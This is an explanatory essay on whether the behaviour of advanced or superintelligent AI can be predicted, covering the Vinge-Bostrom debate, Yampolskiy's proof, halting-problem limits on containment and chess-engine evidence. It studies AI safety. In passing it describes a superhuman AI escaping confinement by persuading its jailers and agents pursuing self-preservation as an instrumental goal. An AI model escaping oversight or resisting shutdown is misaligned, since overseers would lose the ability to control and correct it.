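# How Predictable Are Advanced AI Systems? What General Principles and Physical Limits Tell Us About Their Behaviour

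## What it means to predict an intelligent system

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), philosophers and forecasters have disagreed since the early 1990s about how far anyone can predict the behaviour of machines more capable than people. They disagree about advanced AI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds the best humans across most intellectual work, and more sharply about superintelligence, a system far beyond the best humans. Nobody has a superintelligence to observe, so people reason about one from physics, the theory of computation, economics and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), or from the record of existing systems.

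A casual player watching a modern chess engine play her club's champion would bet on the engine at almost any odds, but she will often be wrong about its next move. If she could predict every move, she could play as well as the engine does. Programmers can predict their own systems' moves little better. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unpredictability of AI* that the makers of Deep Blue (chess), Watson (*Jeopardy!*) and AlphaZero (Go) did not know what their programs would decide at each turn. They could foresee only that each program would try to win, and all three won.

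### Four kinds of prediction

Predictability is a matter of degree. The physicist Michael Nielsen, commenting on the question in 1998, considered an event predictable when we have grounds for thinking some possible futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability. Claims about AI also differ in subject, and it helps to distinguish four kinds.

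Predicting moves means saying which particular actions a person or system will take. A waiter who knows a regular will order the soup predicts a move, and so does a programmer who can say which word a chatbot will produce next.

Predicting outcomes means saying what a system's actions will lead to without knowing what those actions will be. A passenger in an unfamiliar city who asks a taxi driver to go to the airport cannot list the turns in advance, but expects to arrive there. The bet on the chess engine is the same kind of prediction. It depends on beliefs about the engine's goal and how good the engine is at achieving it, either of which can be wrong.

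Predicting a statistical pattern means estimating how often something will happen across many cases, without predicting any single case. Motor insurers can estimate roughly how many of their customers will crash next year without knowing which ones. If a company sends its chatbot ten thousand requests for help with a crime and it complies with fifty, the company can expect it to comply with about fifty of the next ten thousand, provided the new requests resemble the old ones.

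A bound is a limit on what any system can do. For example, no AI can send a signal faster than light, and no chess engine can checkmate a bare king with only a king and a bishop. Bounds are useful because they apply to every system, however intelligent, but they leave much of a system's behaviour open. Knowing the bishop rule does not help a casual player guess the next move or, in most games, the winner.

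A claim can fail at one of these levels and hold at another. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes a terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, but everybody knows roughly what the explosion will do. Conversely, a trading program might follow a single instruction, to sell whenever a share falls two per cent within a minute. Anyone can predict its every move from the share price, but if hundreds of firms run it at once, it becomes very hard to predict where prices will end up.

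In physics, Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy cites, studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by a fixed rule. For some of these grids, the only way to learn the exact later state is to run every step. They found that a coarser model, which leaves out small details, can still reproduce the large-scale behaviour.

Much of the disagreement over AI comes from people switching between levels of prediction without saying so. Yampolskiy argues that nobody will ever be able to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a smarter system will take, even if they know its goals. But he accepts that statistical predictions can beat chance, and that people can typically foresee a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps.

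### What a system can do and what it will do

Forecasting what a system will be able to do differs from forecasting what it will do. A language model (a program that learns from huge quantities of text to continue a passage, and that underlies today's chatbots) may have the knowledge needed to write a computer virus and still decline to write one. Researchers forecast abilities with test scores and trend lines, but the dispute over predictability is about conduct, meaning which of its abilities a system will actually use.

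Every limit on what a system can do is also a limit on what it will do. Greater ability can also make a system's conduct easier to predict in one respect and harder in another. For example, a stronger chess engine wins more reliably, but with moves that fewer spectators would have found.

### Agents, goals and training

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. People and firms are agents, and so is a chess engine, though only within chess. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to a final one. For a student who waits tables to pay for medical school, wages are an instrumental goal. The distinction matters for prediction because an observer may know one kind of goal without the other. We may have no idea what a stranger's final goals are, but we can be fairly confident that he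 would rather have money than not.

An expected-utility maximiser is an idealised agent that scores every outcome with a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the score is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the action. For example, suppose a delivery robot's only goal is to lose as few minutes as possible. The short road takes 10 minutes, but one time in five a jam makes it 60. The long road always takes 25. The short road takes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 minutes on average, so the robot chooses it. If jams come two times in five, the average rises to 30 minutes and the robot chooses the long road. Someone who knows the robot's utilities and its beliefs about traffic can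 predict its choice without knowing how it is wired. This method requires coherence, which means that preferences and actions are consistent enough to be described as the pursuit of one set of goals. People often fall short of that, and AI systems may too.

When several agents interact, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two rival shops set prices, perhaps with pricing software. If both charge a high price, each earns 10, and if both charge a low price, each earns 5. If only one charges the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. Each shop therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does (15 instead of 10, or 5 instead of 2), so the only equilibrium is for both to charge it. An economist would predict this outcome for shopkeepers and programs alike, provided that each side pursues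 only its own profit and they compete only once. If they compete every day, they may keep prices high, and the theory then allows more than one equilibrium.

None of this establishes what a present-day AI system wants, or whether "wants" is the right word. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its aim into the code, whereas a language model's developers write a learning procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers. This process, called training, first makes the model better at predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection, and later makes it give answers that human or automatic graders prefer. No one specifies the resulting behaviour line by line, and a developer who wants to know what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation usually has to test it.

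### The exchange of 1998

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, shaped much of the present dispute. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the "singularity", noting that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for the acceleration of progress in general. Vinge thought that "our old models must be discarded" at that point, because the minds driving events would exceed our own.

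The economist Robin Hanson thought that talk about Vinge's idea of a singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he describes inviting 34 people to write comments. Thirteen did so, and Vinge answered them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could then join an open discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

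The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the comment that bears most directly on prediction. It appears again in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*. Bostrom observed that people used "the singularity" for at least three separate things:

- Verticality: a time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
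- Unpredictability: a time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom argued that the first two could come true while the last failed, and he doubted the last. He called it a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the world after superintelligence is impossible, not just limited. Anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to steer events, because they could not tell what any action now would lead to. In a later essay, *The Future of Humanity*, he made a similar argument against Crow and Sarewitz. They had called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future and asked instead for, among other things, a capacity to learn from experience. Bostrom replied that lessons from the past are useful only if we correctly predict that they will apply to the future.

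Bostrom also made his own predictions, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. He predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of space colonisation, spreading in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents competed, we could use economic rationality to predict some of what they did. He also reasoned that a powerful enough agent will arrange the world to suit its values, and that people would build the superintelligence, so we might forecast the future by working out what values its builders would have.

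These are forecasts of outcomes, and each depends on a disputed premise. The forecast of a colonisation wave assumes that almost any superintelligence would want more territory and materials. The appeal to economics assumes that agents will be coherent enough for economic theory to describe them. The forecast from the builders' values now looks the weakest, because Bostrom supposed that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. That assumption is natural for a program whose aim is written into its code, but much harder to justify for a system that gets its behaviour from training. Bostrom added that someone might know which values had prevailed and still be unable to work out, or even imagine, what the resulting world was like.

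Other commentators objected to how the word "unknowable" affected discussion. Anders Sandberg, quoted in a comment by the writer Damien Broderick, complained that people said "we cannot predict anything" about the world after the singularity and stopped there, much as a believer might end a conversation by invoking the will of God. The programmer Hal Finney criticised the comparison of people to insects. In the list discussion between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he noted that insects predict a lot about us at the level that concerns them. A butterfly flees large animals, and since some humans do try to catch butterflies, its instinct embodies a successful model of humanity. By the same reasoning, he thought, we might draw some simple conclusions about far greater minds even if we could not understand most of their thinking.

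Vinge still had an intuition in favour of the strong claim but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. On the list, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible within some years and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the same list, was by then mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and found the softer wording hard to object to. But nine days later he wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and gave up on his attempt at a focused discussion.

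### Four views and where they part

"Less understandable" does not specify how much less, or at which level. People now give four answers. The first is that minds smarter than ours are beyond our understanding, so we can only guess what they will do. The second is that we can often predict where a smarter agent will end up, but not how it will get there. The third is that physics, computation, economics and game theory apply to any intelligence, so we already know a good deal about minds we have never met. The fourth is that behaviour depends on how developers train each system, so we can only discover it by measuring.

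People who hold these views part on five points:

- Whether humans stand to future AI as chimpanzees stand to humans. The rival idea, universality, is that a mind past some threshold can understand anything understandable, given time and memory.
- How much physics and computation rule out, and whether the things they rule out are ones that anybody was worried about.
- Whether AI systems behave as economics and game theory predict, which depends on how coherent they are and how they respond to incentives.
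- Whether agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Yampolskiy treats it as settled, and Bostrom's colonisation wave needs something like it.
- What follows from unknown unknowns, the possibilities that nobody has thought of, as opposed to those that people recognise but cannot put odds on.

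## The view that minds smarter than ours cannot be predicted

### Vinge's wall across the future

People who hold this view think that nobody can say what a mind smarter than ours will do, however much they know about its makers or its goals. The best-known statement of the view is Vinge's 1993 essay, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Any forecast about society contains a model of the people whose decisions matter. An economist forecasting petrol sales models drivers, and a general planning a defence models the opposing general. These models describe actors of roughly human intelligence, because nobody has observed smarter ones. If smarter actors take over the important decisions, the models will describe the wrong actors and the forecasts will no longer apply.

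Vinge compared the change to the step from animals to humans. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge expected machines to run these mental trials at far higher speeds. He thought science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology will make possible, were the first to feel the difficulty, which he described as "an opaque wall across the future".

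Greater speed alone would not make a mind impossible for us to model. Vinge called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity" and a better kind of mind "strong superhumanity". He doubted that a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would produce even one human insight. He admitted that it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like.

Even in 1998, when he claimed only that progress would become "less understandable", he thought the change might be as great as that from a chimpanzee or a goldfish to a human. In the discussion between Finney and colleagues, he wrote that he enjoyed speculating about the world afterwards, and joked that he had no business doing so. Of several scenarios, he ranked a very rapid takeoff as the most likely. The second most likely was that nothing would happen because people would never learn to manage complex software.

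The argument is a good reason to distrust models built on human-level actors, but it does not show that every model will fail. Vinge used one himself when he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman AI safely confined. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, then over some years of your own time you would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He could predict the escape without knowing what the advice would be.

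### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy tries to replace the intuition with a proof that nobody can accurately predict a smarter system's decisions. He argues by contradiction, which means assuming the opposite of a claim and showing that the assumption cannot be true:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
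3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof works well for a casual player watching a chess engine, if she can rely only on her own thinking about the position.

People often predict choices that they could not have made themselves. A court clerk who has worked with a judge for twenty years may predict her sentences from his knowledge of her, without being able to weigh the law as she does, so the second step fails. The third step fails when somebody runs a copy of a chess program and reads off its next move. She can then make the same decisions as the program, but she is no better at chess. To rule out such cases, Yampolskiy would have to add that the predictor may use only her own reasoning about the problem, which would make the conclusion close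 to true by definition.

The conclusion is also narrow, because the proof rules out only predicting every decision. A forecaster could be right about 99 decisions in every 100 without contradicting it. Yampolskiy allows for statistical predictions that beat chance, and the subtitle of the 2020 journal version limits the claim to "accurately predicting all actions" of a smarter agent.

For the cases in between, he suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observer has to revise her beliefs after seeing what the system does. As a rule of thumb, he expects this surprise to grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence. But the rule does not fit all of his evidence, because he also reports that a program less capable than a person can be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to explore.

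The proof does not establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. Nobody can predict all of a chess engine's moves, but its programmers can be sure it will never send an email if it has no means of doing so. This example does not show whether anybody could restrict a superintelligence in the same way.

Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a doctoral student in the philosophy of AI, has posted a more detailed version of the argument, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI*. It starts from the idea that an intelligent agent needs a good model of its surroundings, and that a more intelligent agent has a better one. To predict the agent's actions, an observer has to capture that model, which an observer with a worse model cannot do. The task also gets harder as the agent becomes more intelligent, so this version has the advantage of applying to gradual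 progress as well as to a finished superintelligence. But a model that is worse overall can still be good on one subject. The clerk may know less about the world than the judge does and still have a very good model of the judge. The paper also claims impossibility only for precise predictions, and grants that good approximations of an agent's goals may be possible.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

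Computer scientists have a more rigorous reason for pessimism about prediction. Consider a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. The program is a few lines long, but nobody knows whether it will ever stop. The halting problem is to find a single method that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no such method exists.

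The proof starts by assuming that a perfect checker exists. A programmer could then use it to build a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when given its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts, so the checker cannot be perfect.

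Rice's theorem extends this result to any behaviour that some programs show and others do not. No general method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Suppose a method could tell whether any program ever prints the word "goodbye". We could take any program, remove its printing commands, and make it print "goodbye" at the end. The new program would print the word exactly when the original one stops, so the method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

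In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply the halting problem to harm. They imagine a program that runs another program and harms people once that program finishes. A method that could always tell whether the first program will do harm could also tell whether the second will stop, and no method can do that for every program. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They therefore argue that no method can block a superintelligence exactly when it would cause harm and let it act the rest of the time.

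Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such questions are in practice with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many marks as possible on a blank tape before stopping. The busy beaver with five internal states, discovered in 1989, writes 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, about 40 other programs of the same size could still have beaten it, because nobody had proved that they would run forever. On this view, if programs this small are hard to analyse, a superintelligence will be far harder.

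The main reply is that people can work out what particular programs will do, even though no method works for every program. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state busy beaver cases this way, working through the programs one at a time and producing a proof that a computer checked. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of pocket calculators. By Rice's theorem, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator. Manufacturers still build reliable calculators, because they can choose a design that they know how to check.

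The theorem also does not apply to a checker that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless. Such a checker will block some safe programs, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues require a checker to allow every harmless action as well as block every harmful one. Engineers already use formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, in areas such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this works only for very restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted.

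That answer is a practical argument, not a theorem, but it has some force. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the theorem leaves room for safe systems, but argue that it shifts the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a system's conduct does not depend on running arbitrary programs. That will be difficult for a flexible intelligence, and they point out that even a language model can run any program if it has an external memory. However, being able to run any program does not make every aspect of a system's conduct unpredictable. A web browser runs whatever code a website sends it. Its designers cannot foresee what all that code will do, but they can design the browser so that the code cannot read the user's files. Such barriers sometimes fail, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that software rarely behaves as intended in all circumstances.

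### What a predictor needs

The halting problem concerns programs with unlimited time and memory. If we ask only whether a program will do something harmful within the next hour, we can always find out by running an exact copy for an hour and watching it. The obstacle is then the time and hardware required. Suppose a system needs 10,000 chips and an hour to reach a decision. A copy on 10,000 similar chips also takes an hour, so it gives no advance warning unless the operators hold back the original. To get the answer in half an hour, they would need hardware twice as fast or a shortcut that the system's designers had missed. They would also need to give the copy the same inputs, which could include almost anything for a system operating in the world.

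Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add an argument from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. According to Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem, anything that controls another system well must contain a model of it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer that a controller for an advanced AI would have to be about as complex as the AI. Such a controller would be very expensive, and it might be just as dangerous as the AI and need predicting just as much.

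This argument is convincing if the aim is to reproduce everything the AI does, but less so if the aim is to control one feature of its behaviour. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees using only a temperature reading, with no model of how the air moves. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse models of cellular automata also succeeded while leaving out fine detail. The resources a predictor needs therefore depend on what it has to predict, and nobody has shown how much detail predicting safety would require.

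### The "prediction problem"

In an essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the larger claim that prediction is a deeper problem than alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. They define the prediction problem as finding a method to tell whether a given system will bring about one of a set of acceptable outcomes, such as all those in which humanity survives. They accept that nobody needs to predict every move, but they doubt that outcomes can be predicted, which makes their claim stronger than Yampolskiy's.

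It may seem that we could avoid the problem by making sure that a system has good goals. They reply that we cannot know a system's goals without predicting its behaviour, and they consider three things that a "goal" might be:

- A summary of behaviour. To say that rabbits like carrots is to say that they tend to eat them, so on this view we learn the goal from the conduct that we wanted to predict.
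- Something that the system learned in training. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may have learned to like red ground, and may start painting the floor when somebody gives it red paint.
- Something that engineers wrote into the system. This would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it a "technological fantasy" for the kinds of AI that people are now building.

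Developers cannot assume that training produced the intended goal, but they can sometimes learn about a system's goals from its behaviour without circular reasoning. People who have watched rabbits eat carrots on Monday can predict that the rabbits will eat carrots on Tuesday. Similarly, the maze robot's developers could test it with red paint in a closed room before they sell it. The main difficulty is that they may not think of using paint, or that the test may be dangerous.

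Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the prediction problem has no solution. An intelligent system deliberates, meaning that it weighs reasons before it acts, and they assume that no such system can know the result for certain before it has finished deliberating. If a fairly simple method could predict whether the system will stay within the acceptable outcomes, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply that method to itself and know the result of its deliberation in advance. This contradicts their assumption, so they conclude that no such method exists.

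They admit that the assumption rests on intuition and that the argument does not apply to predictions that are merely probable, because people often predict their own choices. One of them can be fairly confident of not having ice cream with dinner without thinking about it at length. Another weakness applies even to predictions made with certainty, because an agent can be sure that its choice will fall within some range without knowing what it will choose. A chess program that considers only legal moves will make a legal move, however long it searches, and proving this would not shorten the search. The set of acceptable outcomes is also such a range, although it is much harder to guarantee that an agent's choice will stay within it.

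Kuhn later wrote a shorter version, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, which leaves out the argument from deliberation as inessential. It keeps the argument from the halting problem and the claim that alignment requires prediction. It also raises the possibility that AI with general, human-like abilities is inherently unsafe, in which case nobody should ever build it. In the comments, one reader objected that most alignment researchers had long ago given up hope of certainty. Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who posts as Max_He-Ho, wrote that inherent unsafety was a possibility to consider, not something they had shown. He added that there might be "all kinds of informal clues for safety".

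His follow-up paper on unpredictability, which argues from agents' models, gives a better reason for worry. A weak system with a slightly wrong goal may do little damage because it pursues the goal too poorly for the error to matter. A stronger system will find more extreme ways to achieve it. A company might tell a delivery robot to save time and forget to mention pedestrians. The omission hardly matters if the robot can only choose between two roads, but a robot that also decides how to drive could endanger pedestrians to save time. So as systems become more capable, our predictions of their goals may stop being accurate enough, even if they remain as accurate as they are now.

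### Bostrom's objection from steering

Bostrom objected that total unpredictability would leave us no reason to try to steer events. This does not show that the claim of unpredictability is false. Nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers, so players have no reason to think one ticket is more likely to win than another, but this does not make the numbers predictable.

The objection is stronger against people who make the strong claim and then offer advice. Vinge wrote that we are free to set the initial conditions and so make a better outcome more likely, although he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to give any probability of catastrophe because, they argue, we cannot foresee how smarter systems will behave. But they also write that their argument is a reason to think catastrophe more likely. They can consistently hold both positions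 only if they know at least something about what such systems tend to do.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is wholly unpredictable can consistently oppose building it, but has no basis for recommending one way of building it over another. She is like a driver who knows nothing about two unmarked roads and so has no reason to prefer either, but who may have a good reason to stay on the road she knows.

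## The view that outcomes can be predicted even when moves cannot

### Vingean uncertainty

People who hold this view agree that nobody can predict every move of a smarter agent, but they think we can still predict the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this situation "Vingean uncertainty". In his account, an observer becomes less sure of the agent's moves but more sure of the outcome as the agent gets smarter.

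Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, restate the idea in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* by extending the bet on a chess engine, in this case Stockfish 17, to AIs that act in the world. They expect such AIs to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward" by routes we cannot foresee.

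You can be surer of who will win a chess game than of the moves that will produce the win. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second machine then chooses its moves by lottery, using your probabilities. At every turn you make the same forecast for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the lottery machine. If Deep Blue plays a move that you gave one chance in fifty, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is probably worse than it looked, whereas a lottery machine that plays the same move has probably blundered. Your forecasts of single moves don't capture this difference because you cannot work out where every sequence of moves leads.

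*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, which Yudkowsky helped found, applies the idea to AI systems that design their own successors. Such a system must approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

### Strategies that nobody foresaw

A related term, "cognitively uncontainable", describes an agent whose possible strategies we cannot all foresee. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that this depends on the task as well as the agent. In tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can already play the game perfectly. In more complex tasks, a smarter agent has more ways to surprise us.

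Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it uses facts we do not know, so that we would not recognise its plan as good even if we saw it in advance. Somebody in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could understand a plan to run river water over the walls. But he would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool the house, because he would not know how gases behave when compressed.

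He could still reasonably bet on the outcome, a cool house, if he knew that a visitor from our time wanted one and had the necessary parts. But he could not have predicted that the gases in many twentieth-century air conditioners would damage the ozone layer, because he could infer almost nothing about side effects from the visitor's goal.

Someone who knows that Stockfish will win a chess game does not know which pieces will be left or where they will stand. This is harmless in chess, where only the result counts. But if a powerful AI reaches its goal, people will care a great deal about everything else that has changed.

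### How confident a forecast can be

Chess ratings show how strong a forecast of this kind can be. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below her opponent can expect to score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a gap of 200 points, 10^0.5 is about 3.2, so the weaker player can expect 1/4.2, or 24% of the points. A gap of 400 points reduces this to 9%. For a gap of 1,000 points, which is roughly the gap between a grandmaster rated 2,500 and a program rated 3,500, 10^2.5 is about 316. The grandmaster can then expect 1/317, or about 0.3%. In a thousand games, that would be three wins, or six draws, and defeat in all the rest.

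Someone who doesn't know how the pieces move could make this forecast with a calculator. The forecast becomes more certain as the gap grows, as Yudkowsky's view implies. But the formula relies on three assumptions that can each fail: that both players start with all their pieces, that both are trying to win, and that a single number describes how good each of them is.

### Why the goal has to be known

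Knowing that a system will achieve its aim does not help us predict the outcome unless we know what that aim is. Even if we know that a brilliant lawyer will get what her client wants, we cannot predict the verdict without knowing who her client is. Similarly, if a programmer reverses a chess program's aim, so that it tries to get checkmated as fast as possible, its skill makes a loss more likely.

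An observer can also easily apply the phrase after the event, by describing whatever an AI system brought about as what it wanted. The claim is a prediction only if the observer identifies the goal from other evidence before seeing the result.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes three ways to learn something about a superintelligence's goals in advance:

- Design. If its builders can give it a stable goal of their choice, we can predict that it will pursue that goal.
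- Inheritance. A system copied in detail from a human brain might keep that person's motives, even after somebody enhances its abilities. Bostrom warns that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them.
- Convergent instrumental reasons. If instrumental convergence holds, we may be able to predict that an agent will try to stay in operation, for example, while knowing almost nothing about what it ultimately wants.

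Bostrom argues that the last method becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a smarter agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

None of these methods gives much information about the final goals of today's systems. Prediction from design requires developers to choose a system's goal reliably, and training does not yet let them do that. Nobody has made a working copy of a human brain that could inherit a person's motives. Language models do learn from human writing, but that writing expresses the motives of many different people and fictional characters, so it does not give a model the motives of any one person. Whether instrumental goals converge is disputed. Even if they do, we could use this to predict an agent's intermediate goals but not its final ones.

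Bostrom's 1998 forecast, which he based on the builders' values, led him to a bolder suggestion, the "track hypothesis". He supposed that the people who matter most when the first superintelligence appears are likely to hold only a fairly small number of values. Each value has a state of the world that satisfies it best, and a superintelligence that holds that value will push the world towards that state, much as a train runs to the end of whichever track it has taken. A forecaster could then list the possible end states and estimate the probability of each.

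This would make the distant future easier to predict than the next decade. But the list is short only if superintelligences have goals that people would choose. Bostrom mentioned a superintelligence that seeks to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, and found it hard to imagine why anybody would build it. A system that gets its goals from training may end up with such a goal without anybody choosing it, so the list could be extremely long. The hypothesis also assumes that one set of values prevails. If several powerful agents want different things, they may settle on a compromise that isn't on the list.

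### Whether superhuman play looks alien

The goal of a game is known, so games are a good place to test the rest of the view. They also show that people may be able to predict more about a smarter agent's moves than Vingean uncertainty suggests.

Ted Sanders, who doubts that AI will transform the world in the next two decades, argues that superhuman chess is fairly familiar. He would bet his life savings that DeepMind's program AlphaZero would win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won one. Yet AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. DeepMind researchers examined its neural network and found quantities that human players also use, such as the difference in material between the two sides, along with many they could not interpret. According to Sanders, experts can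 usually explain why an AlphaZero move was a leading candidate, even if they cannot explain why AlphaZero chose it over the alternatives. He concludes that the program mostly does what good players do, but more effectively and consistently.

Explaining a move after seeing it is much easier than predicting it. But an expert who can narrow thirty legal moves to three or four serious candidates has still predicted a lot, and a beginner could not do this. How well an observer can predict a smarter player therefore depends partly on how much the observer knows about the game.

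People can also learn some of what such a program has discovered. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internals for chess concepts beyond existing human knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small. The researchers had also selected concepts that a second program could learn, so the study does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human players.

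Some of Sanders's readers replied that Go looks different. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. In the following years, professionals changed their openings and began invading the corner early, which teachers had long discouraged. One reader suggested comparing games in order of complexity. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never surprises us, AlphaZero's chess occasionally surprises experts, and the best Go programs surprise them more often. If this trend continues, we should expect much stranger behaviour in the real world, which is far more complicated than Go.

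The trend is suggestive, but it is based on three games, and the differences between them have other explanations. For example, people may have had worse theories about Go openings than about chess openings.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, also used Go to suggest how losing to a much better player would look. AlphaGo's games looked evenly matched to human players, but the machine won in the end. If that were typical, people in conflict with a superintelligence might think the contest was close until it was too late. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that this at least partly invalidated his post. He thought it might take several years to find out what truly superhuman Go looks like.

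### When the stronger player starts with fewer pieces

Sanders also used chess to argue that intelligence cannot overcome every disadvantage. He put AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and estimated that it would play at about 1,500 without its queen, based on grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. A grandmaster rated 2,500 should therefore beat it reliably. With a rating 1,000 points lower, AlphaZero would score about 0.3% of the available points under the Elo formula.

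DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built an open-source program on the same principles called Leela Chess Zero, or Leela. Special versions of Leela now play on the website Lichess at "odds", starting the game without one or more pieces. Kaufman runs them on his home computers. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman and another contributor describe how volunteers train these versions. A strong network starts a piece down and plays hundreds of thousands of games against a network that imitates human players. It learns how to play with the handicap and which mistakes people tend to make. During a game, the program searches for moves that a human is likely to answer badly.

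Leela's results have improved quickly. In March 2024, before this training began, David Navara beat Leela at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a specially trained version then beat another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, by a wide margin. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, did worse. He lost 14–2 at knight odds, and then lost again when Leela gave up a rook (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025).

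| Opponent | What Leela gave up | Time for each player | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, 2024 | Knight | Rapid and blitz games | 3–7 |
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Joel Benjamin, 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3½–4½ |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
| Players in Jerusalem, 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
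| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Xiong won in a public challenge with a $300 prize, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela started without its queen, and its opponents without one knight. Several other grandmasters tried and failed, and at this time limit Xiong was the only player to win more games than he lost.

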